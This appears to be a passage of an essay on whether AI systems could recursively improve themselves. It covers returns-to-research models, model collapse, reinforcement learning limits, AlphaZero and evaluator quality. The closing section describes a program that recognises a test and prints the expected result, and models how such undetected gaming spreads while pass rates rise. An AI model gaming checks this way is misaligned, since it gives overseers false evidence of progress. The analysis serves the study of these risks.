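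Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and about every thousand years under farming, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. A similar jump would produce an economy that doubles in a week to a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one small group could have such growth to itself.

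Yudkowsky answered that throughout this history people improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, while their brains stayed nearly the same. An AI that can also improve its own equivalent of a brain is outside the range of Hanson's examples.

Developments since 2008 partly support each of them. AI has advanced through thousands of modest improvements and a worldwide supply chain for chips, much as Hanson would have expected. But a few companies do most of the leading work, and one model can run as a very large number of copies, each working on a different small improvement. An explosion could therefore come from small improvements, if AI systems make them fast enough, and may not need a brilliant insight.

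### A model of the software loop

Chalmers described how gains in computer speed alone might produce rapid and extensive improvement. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

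This works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but chip doublings have taken more over time. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the regular doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An explosion needs the supply of thinking to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

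In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast ideas get harder to find with how fast the AI research workforce grows. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next two doublings take three and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number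 of papers needed for each doubling.

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, here the amount of research that AI can do with one unit of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.
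- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then after efficiency has doubled, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate.

Once AI does all the research, effort is the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

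dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C fixed, this rate depends only on A. If λ is greater than β, the rate rises as software improves, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, the rate falls. The returns ratio r is λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

Researchers can estimate the ratio r from periods when humans did the research. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. Each doubling of cumulative research then doubles efficiency r times.

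When λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. They expect this sharp initial speed-up because the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

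| r | Days taken by the first five doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 6 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | under 3 months |

Even when progress eventually fizzles out, it is fast at first. With r at 0.7, software becomes about thirty times more efficient in the first ten months, which Forethought compares with the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software, better chips and higher spending combined. With r at 3, the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than three months, so it must stop applying before then.

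Some papers use r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values otherwise differ. For a chess program discussed below, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, which gives a ratio of about 0.82 and an exponent of 0.92. The ratio alone doesn't determine the pace. With these values, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last, but with the same ratio and λ at 1, it would take 16% longer.

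The model also leaves out the time needed to train each new system, and any shortage of compute for experiments.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

The most detailed published estimates come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, who studied five kinds of software.

| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
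| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The chess data are by far the best. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength, which they converted into savings of computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes to the program. Their estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1. Their chess work also exposed a problem with the popular shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The shortcut gives about 2.4, roughly three times the value they got by fitting the full equation.

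For each of the other fields, they had only one number for progress, an average over the whole period, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, they could not test whether the equation fits at all. The highest estimate, for logic solvers, is based on especially little evidence. According to another paper, algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Since computer speed is traditionally taken to double every two years, they inferred that the solvers' efficiency had doubled every two years as well.

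Several of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. In the software loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the relevant quantity is the compute needed to run a model. The vision figure measures the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives the chess result the most weight and finds no strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. Hardware was improving throughout the periods studied and may have made many of the software discoveries possible. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic based on the same data. They argue that narrow measures of efficiency miss wholly new abilities, as well as techniques that multiply the gains from better training, such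 as giving a model tools. Each of these two factors might double r. Including them gave a range of about 1 to 4, which Eth and Davidson cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their size is guesswork and large enough to determine the conclusion.

Later estimates have stayed close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from Davidson and Houlden and, for language models, 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) from Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He bases it mainly on the decline in the computation that language models need to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by that of staff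 at leading AI companies, 0.86. The same shortcut went wrong for chess, though it may work better here if both rates have been steady.

The choice of efficiency data alone can move the result to either side of the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all the software that goes into a leading model. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give values of r from about 0.5 to 2.7.

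Tadepalli also questions whether r is enough. The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI can do only some research tasks at first. An explosion requires that AI need fewer and fewer resources to do those tasks, and that the share of tasks only people can do fall fast enough. If that share doesn't fall, human work becomes the bottleneck, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. A fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks if their efficiency doesn't improve. Tadepalli infers how fast the human-only share is falling from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that it is probably falling fast enough. The comparable ratio is 3.45,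 though its interval, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values below 1.

When Tadepalli drew every input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. Forethought had earlier given roughly even odds that the software loop would accelerate, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

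Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the self-improvement loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself, and that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They think this effect is growing. The result is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration today, but it doesn't settle what would happen after full automation.

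Taken together, the estimates suggest that a software explosion is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary but argues that governments should still prepare urgently, because the consequences would be great and the time to respond might be short.

### How far software could improve

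r can't stay above 1 forever, because at the limit of what fixed hardware can do, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the first AI able to do all AI research should already be close to that limit. They restate the old argument from evolution that people are presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. They add that people differ widely in ability, and that human societies still gain from larger populations and greater specialisation.

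Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that training efficiency could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. A person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn what an adult knows, based on thirty years at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, so better software could gain five orders of magnitude by matching human efficiency. Forethought then allows another seven for learning more efficiently than people do.

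The first part has a precedent, since the brain already learns this efficiently. But Carlsmith's figure has wide uncertainty, so the estimate for this part does too. The 10²⁹ is also an assumption about the future, and if AI reaches expert level with less training compute, less of the gap will remain. The second part has no working example. The estimate counts only training, though, so improvements in how a finished model uses compute could add to it.

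Twelve orders of magnitude is forty doublings, or about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by Forethought's conversion. If the first doubling took one month, software would complete all forty in about nine months with r fixed at 1.2, but would need around 35,000 years with r fixed at 0.7. A distant ceiling therefore matters little if r is well below 1, because improvement would almost stop long before reaching it.

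How r falls on the way to the ceiling may matter more than its starting value. Suppose it declines in a straight line, reaching zero after twelve orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after two orders of magnitude, so the acceleration ends once software is about a hundred times more efficient. If it starts at 3, the acceleration lasts for eight orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured the shape of this decline. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after about three orders of magnitude, and also fairly plausible that it would run for six or more.

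Even if the software loop slowed down, other loops could follow. AI could design better chips, and robots could eventually build the factories that make them. Past research on computer hardware has yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold for acceleration. Forethought gives a 75% chance of acceleration if AI automates chip design as well as software, and 90% if it also automates chip production. By its estimates, all three loops together could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude using only energy captured on Earth. But new chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years to build, so an explosion that depended on them would probably start much more slowly.

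## The view that a system cannot keep improving on its own output

In the equation for the software loop, compute and efficient software produce better software, and there is no term for data. Some critics consider this a serious omission, arguing that a model trained only on its own output can't gain new information about the world and may lose some of what it had. They are right about a loop that receives nothing from outside, but real loops take in test results, measurements and new data. The dispute is therefore about how much outside information a loop needs and how quickly it can get it.

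### What a closed loop cannot add

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, written K. If a program p turns an input y into an output x, then

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(y) + c

where c is a small constant. This holds because a description of p followed by a description of y is already a description of x. Running the program in a loop hardly changes the result. To describe what the loop has produced after n rounds, one only has to add the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. A billion rounds therefore add about 30 bits, as much as four typed characters.

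A related result, the data-processing inequality, covers models that learn from samples. If a successor learns about the world only through its predecessor's output, it can't contain more information about the world than the predecessor did. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) applies this to language models that train on their own text. Each generation can't recover information the last one lost, so pure self-imitation can at best preserve what the model already has. Zenil concludes that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible".

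The inequality is sound, but this conclusion goes beyond it, because information in this sense is different from ability. K does not account for how long a program takes to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could in principle work out perfect play by checking every possible game. Perfect play therefore contains hardly more information than the rules, but the program would take too long for anyone to run. A machine that plays well is still far more capable than one that only knows the rules. Similarly, the AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture follows from axioms that mathematicians already had.

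John von Neumann thought about ability in this way when he asked, in the 1940s, whether a machine could build another more complex than itself. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he believed that machines below a critical size could make only simpler ones, while those above it could make more complex ones. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", which a longer description doesn't guarantee. A system without new data can thus keep getting better at working out what follows from the data it has, but it can't find out the melting point of an untested alloy unless that follows from the data too.

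Zenil accepts that outside input changes the result. In his idealised model, if a fixed share α of each generation's training data is real, the gap between the model and the truth is multiplied by 1−α each generation. With 10% real data, about a third of the gap remains after ten generations. He also accepts that a system can improve without outside data if a game engine or compiler can check its output exactly. For him, the important condition is that the system's output is tested in ways that don't depend on what the system has already learned.

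His case against recursive self-improvement therefore depends on assuming that autonomy means the share of outside data falls towards zero. But a system can be independent of people and still get data from the world. An AI that designs and runs its own training experiments may need no new human data, yet the results are still outside data because the AI can't decide what they will be.

### How models collapse

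In practice, a model trained only to imitate an earlier model's output usually performs worse than the earlier model. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. For example, suppose that a model writes 1,000 items and its successor learns to reproduce exactly the frequencies in that sample. A fact with a probability of 0.001 per item has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the sample. If it is missing, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and it never returns. Otherwise, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

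An overall measure of variety would barely reflect this. Diversity can be defined as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. When a model draws twice from the N items it learned, it picks the same item both times with probability 1/N. If it picks two separate items, they differ as often as two draws from the previous model would. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1−1/N each generation. With N at 1,000, it falls by only 1% in ten generations and takes almost 700 to halve. A model could keep doing well on tests of typical cases long after it had lost most of the rare facts.

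Real models can generalise, so they may reconstruct a missing fact from related ones. But they also introduce errors that exact copying would not. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error: the sample is limited, the network can represent only so much, and training fails to find the best version of the network. The next generation of models then learns the resulting errors as if they were facts.

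Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024, when they showed that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rare cases first. Their work raised the worry that AI-written text on the web would ruin future models. But most early studies assumed that each generation's output replaces all earlier data, and developers usually keep their old data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether models trained on earlier models' output still get worse if the older data is kept. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, and its successor trained either on those alone or on those plus all the earlier ones. When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-out stories rose, and by the eighth generation one model was writing nonsense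 such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when an ever larger set of new stories replaced the old ones, so the extra data was not the main reason that accumulation helped.

A simple linear model explains the difference. If the squared error from random noise in the first generation is 1, each later generation adds another 1 when it trains only on the latest batch. If generation i instead trains on i times as much data, all of it new, it adds 1/i. If the batches accumulate, the latest is only 1/i of the training set, so its noise is diluted by a factor of i and it adds 1/i² to the squared error.

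| Training data for generation i | Error added | Total after 100 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1 | 100 | None |
| All new, but i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 | None |
| All batches so far | 1/i² | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation worked less well in an image model trained on faces, where it slowed the decline without stopping it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Even where accumulation works fully, it keeps the error bounded but doesn't make the model better with each generation.

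### How much real data is enough

Developers who collect text from the web can't reliably tell which of it a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this situation in the simplest setting, estimating the mean and spread of a bell curve. In each round, a growing pool of data receives an unlabelled mixture of real and generated samples. They proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

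Σ (1 − αₜ) × nₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Here αₜ is the generated share of the new batch (the reverse of Zenil's α), nₜ is the size of that batch and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the fresh real data as a share of the whole pool. If batches are of equal size, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/t, and any fixed share of real data is enough because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough, as 1/log t does but 1/√t does not.

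Zenil, by contrast, derives collapse whenever the share of real data goes to zero. The two results are compatible because they treat error differently. In Zenil's model, every generation adds the same amount of random error, as happens when developers discard old data. In a growing pool, each new batch affects the model less than the last, so the added error shrinks.

Convergence can still be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer show that it proceeds at the best possible rate if less than half of each new batch is generated, and slows beyond that. Their equations imply that with 90% generated data, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much if all of it is real. This may explain the evidence, cited in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), that small, fixed shares of real data don't prevent collapse. A bell curve is also an easy case,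 because its mean and spread determine how often every rare value occurs, whereas a language model has to learn many rare facts separately. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

Model collapse is a real hazard of careless training, but a poor argument that self-improvement must fail, because developers can keep old data, add new data and filter what their models write. Filtering also lets a successor train on better work than the current model usually produces. For example, if a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the developer can keep only the correct ones for training.

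### Creating ability or bringing it out

Selection could still have a limit if it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this "sharpening". A model may be better at recognising good answers than at producing them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Training it on the answers it rates highest can then improve its output without any outside signal. But once the model reliably gives those answers, this training can't improve it further.

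A model that revises its own answers without further training can stop improving even sooner. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three models revise their own answers ten times. The amount of text they changed per revision fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, and accuracy on arithmetic and code didn't systematically improve. A single outside check in the third round made the changes larger again. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models were small and old, and a larger edit isn't necessarily a better one.

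Reinforcement learning is a harder test for the sharpening account because it adds feedback from outside the model. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this lets models solve problems they previously could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Large values of k reveal rare abilities. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

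The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers read the reasoning for 25 of the hardest school-level problems that a base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

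Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what a model could solve. This suggests that the networks had room to learn more but couldn't get what they needed from their own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A common training method has a model attempt the same problem several times, then scores each attempt by how much its reward differs from the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher model's worked examples for twenty problems near the edge of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher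 on average than in the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the improvement began with a teacher's examples, it doesn't show that a model can learn to solve such problems on its own.

### Evidence that training can go further

Other experiments have taken models past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that no model could have seen solutions. On one type of puzzle, a model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of zero. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, as Cai and colleagues' explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues began instead by rewarding the model for each test its program passed. Once this had produced a few complete solutions, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success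 rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit thus gave the model something to learn from where its own attempts had not. Anyone who stopped training after 400 steps would have concluded that it didn't work. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which longer training expanded a model's abilities on puzzles it was initially weak at.

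Longer training doesn't always keep expanding the set of problems a model can solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early in training and then levelled off, while the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) kept rising. An average can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a model became able to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes such losses to forgetting. Learning hard problems expanded the set of problems the models could solve but made them worse at easy ones.

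The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning before the model had studied worked solutions to the same questions, and pass@32 went up. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen only one method of solving synthetic maths problems learned to apply it to longer problems, but did not discover the other method. Models that had seen both learned when to use each. Reinforcement learning seems better at extending and choosing between methods than at inventing them.

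Results on long tasks may be the most relevant to research. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act, see the result and act again. These agents stayed ahead of their base models even as the number of attempts grew, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for single answers. The trained agents' individual actions were mostly no better. On coding tasks, the trained agent had mainly learned to recover from errors. It chose the better next step in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% of those that followed a mistake.

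Such gains make it hard to distinguish creating an ability from bringing out an existing one. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If it learns to notice and fix its mistakes, it may succeed regularly, although it could already perform every step. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the trained agent's individual actions were fairly plausible under the base model, yet the complete record of a successful run was typically about 10⁹⁹ times more likely under the trained model. Much of that factor reflects exact wording, and other wordings would also have worked, but the base model would not have produced that run in any realistic number of attempts.

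Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Their finding is good evidence that reinforcement learning on short problems can stall, and some later work supports it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, before training, a small model could already solve within 64 attempts all 29 problems that it began to get right after training. But the finding doesn't establish a general ceiling, because most of these experiments used small models, and the results on long tasks suggest that reliably combining familiar steps can amount to a new ability.

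### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest counterexample to the view that a system can't keep improving on its own output. It learned chess without any human games, and within four hours of training it played better than the strongest chess program of the time.

AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would suggest alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search selected and to predict the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

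All of AlphaZero's training data came from its own play, but the rules of chess determined which moves were legal and who had won. The rules provided an exact outside signal for millions of games and took very little computation to apply. The information bound didn't stop the program from improving, because good play follows from the rules and AlphaZero had enough computing power to work much of it out.

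Zenil accepts this example but argues that no perfect verifier exists for language, open-ended reasoning or the physical world. This does limit the analogy, but AI research lies somewhere between chess and those fields. A computer can measure exactly how fast a program runs, or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but it can't as easily measure whether a research question is worth asking. How far improvement can go with imperfect verifiers is a separate problem. Experiments are also slower than games, since a chess program can play a game in seconds, while a company may have to train a model for weeks to test an idea.

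### Data that only the world can supply

If self-improvement depends on outside information, the supply of that information could become the limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents this argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI. Reed points out that AI research depends on many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done, so more efficient learning can't make up for the missing data.

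Collecting such data takes time. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks an AI would first need months of these recordings, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. These delays could add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a shortage of experts. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design its tasks, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

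Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to need far less new data once it learns more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so much more efficient learning is possible. If AI systems improved their general learning method on digital tasks, where they can generate practice problems and check the answers, they might need only a little real-world data to adapt to other work. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to find ways around shortages.

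The history of self-driving cars suggests that this may not be quick. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the cars' development resembled AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints slowed every round of learning. Still, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours doesn't start from nothing, and neither would an AI with a broad understanding of the world. It isn't known how much real-world data such an AI would need, and the choice between Reed's view and Davidson's largely depends on the answer.

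Reed's argument is stronger for chip factories than for software research. AI companies already have records of their code, experiments and results, and can produce more by running more experiments. The hardware loops that might follow a software explosion would depend much more on information from machines and people. But even software research needs some data that arrives slowly. A company can learn certain facts about the largest models only by training one, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

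## The view that improvement goes only as far as the evaluator is right

A loop can take in plenty of outside information and still go wrong, because an evaluator has to use that information to decide what to keep. If the evaluator scores the worse of two versions higher, the loop adopts that version and builds on it. Some researchers conclude that a loop improves only what its evaluator rewards, so the evaluator's errors set a practical ceiling. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, every self-improvement loop depends on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and the quality of that substitute limits how far the loop can get.

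This view is hard to dispute if the evaluator never changes. The disagreement is about how high the ceiling is and whether evaluators can improve as fast as the systems they judge.

### A hierarchy of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how hard they are to satisfy with bad work.

| Evaluator | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
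| Execution feedback | A test suite, a benchmark or a timer | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Learned judge | A model that scores essays | Work that only looks good |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its own answer | Mistakes the model is sure about |

Evaluators lower in the table are less reliable but can be used on more tasks. Few useful claims have a formal proof, many more things can be run and tested, and a model can score anything. In a well-known study that the survey cites, learned judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Self-assessment has a worse problem, because training that rewards a model for confidence rewards its most confident mistakes the most.

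According to the survey, self-improvement has worked best where the evaluator is near the top of this hierarchy. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law", and it has other possible explanations. Mathematics and programming have the best evaluators, but each attempt in these fields also takes few resources, so systems can make millions of them, and AI companies have worked hard on both fields. We would expect this pattern if evaluators set the ceiling, but it can't show how much of the difference in results is due to them.

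### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found a way to measure the generation-verification gap, meaning how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. A model answers a question many times and scores its own answers, and the researchers discard those with low scores. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

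Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts, and 55% of the answers it keeps are right. The gap is 15 points. It would be zero if the scores carried no information, and negative if the model tended to score its wrong answers above its right ones. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. Here it is 15/60, or 25%.

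The experiments used 128 answers per question from models of up to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under almost every scoring method. When models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with their training compute. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models benefited from checking their solutions. One of these models solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were right.

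The gain didn't last when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers the models had rated highly. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in small and large models. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

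They also paired models with different judges. A stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to spot. This is some of the most direct evidence that an evaluator becomes less useful as the system it judges improves. The models are old, so we can infer little about current models from the exact figures.

Later work suggests that the gap between recognising and producing facts changes during training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact, and the gap usually closed with more training. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Nothing in the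 training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Scientific literature often has the same problem, since a new result may replace an older one without mentioning it. A judge trained this way could approve research based on a finding that later work had overturned.

### What repeated selection does to errors

An evaluator can make many mistakes and still support a lot of improvement if the mistakes are random. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right, and that the evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The developer trains the next model on the answers that pass, and the new model gives right and wrong answers in exactly the same proportion as those answers. Each round then multiplies the odds of being right by nine (0.9/0.1). The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 1 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 81 to 1. After three rounds, about one answer in 80 is wrong, although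 the evaluator misjudges one in ten.

This depends on the errors being independent. A wrong answer that passes by luck in one round must be as likely as any other to fail in the next. Now suppose instead that 2% of the original answers are wrong in a way that the evaluator never detects. A program might, for example, recognise the test and print the expected result without doing the calculation. The evaluator still catches 90% of the other wrong answers, which make up 88% of the total. After n rounds, right answers, undetectable mistakes and other mistakes are in the ratio

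10 × 0.9ⁿ : 2 : 88 × 0.1ⁿ

| Rounds | Right, if errors are independent | Right, with undetectable mistakes | Undetectable mistakes | Share that would pass the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 78% | 21% | 91% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 75% | 25% | 93% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | 51% | 49% | 95% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 17% | 83% | 98% |

The last three columns show the case with undetectable mistakes. Accuracy peaks after three rounds and then falls. After about fifteen rounds, the undetectable mistakes are as common as the right answers, and they then outnumber them, because right answers still fail one time in ten while these mistakes never fail. If right answers always passed too, there would still be five of them for every undetectable mistake, and accuracy would level off at 83%.

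The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer looking only at the evaluator's results would see steady progress while the model got worse. Testing the evaluator beforehand might not have revealed the problem either, because it passes 12% of the wrong original answers, compared with 10% in the independent case.

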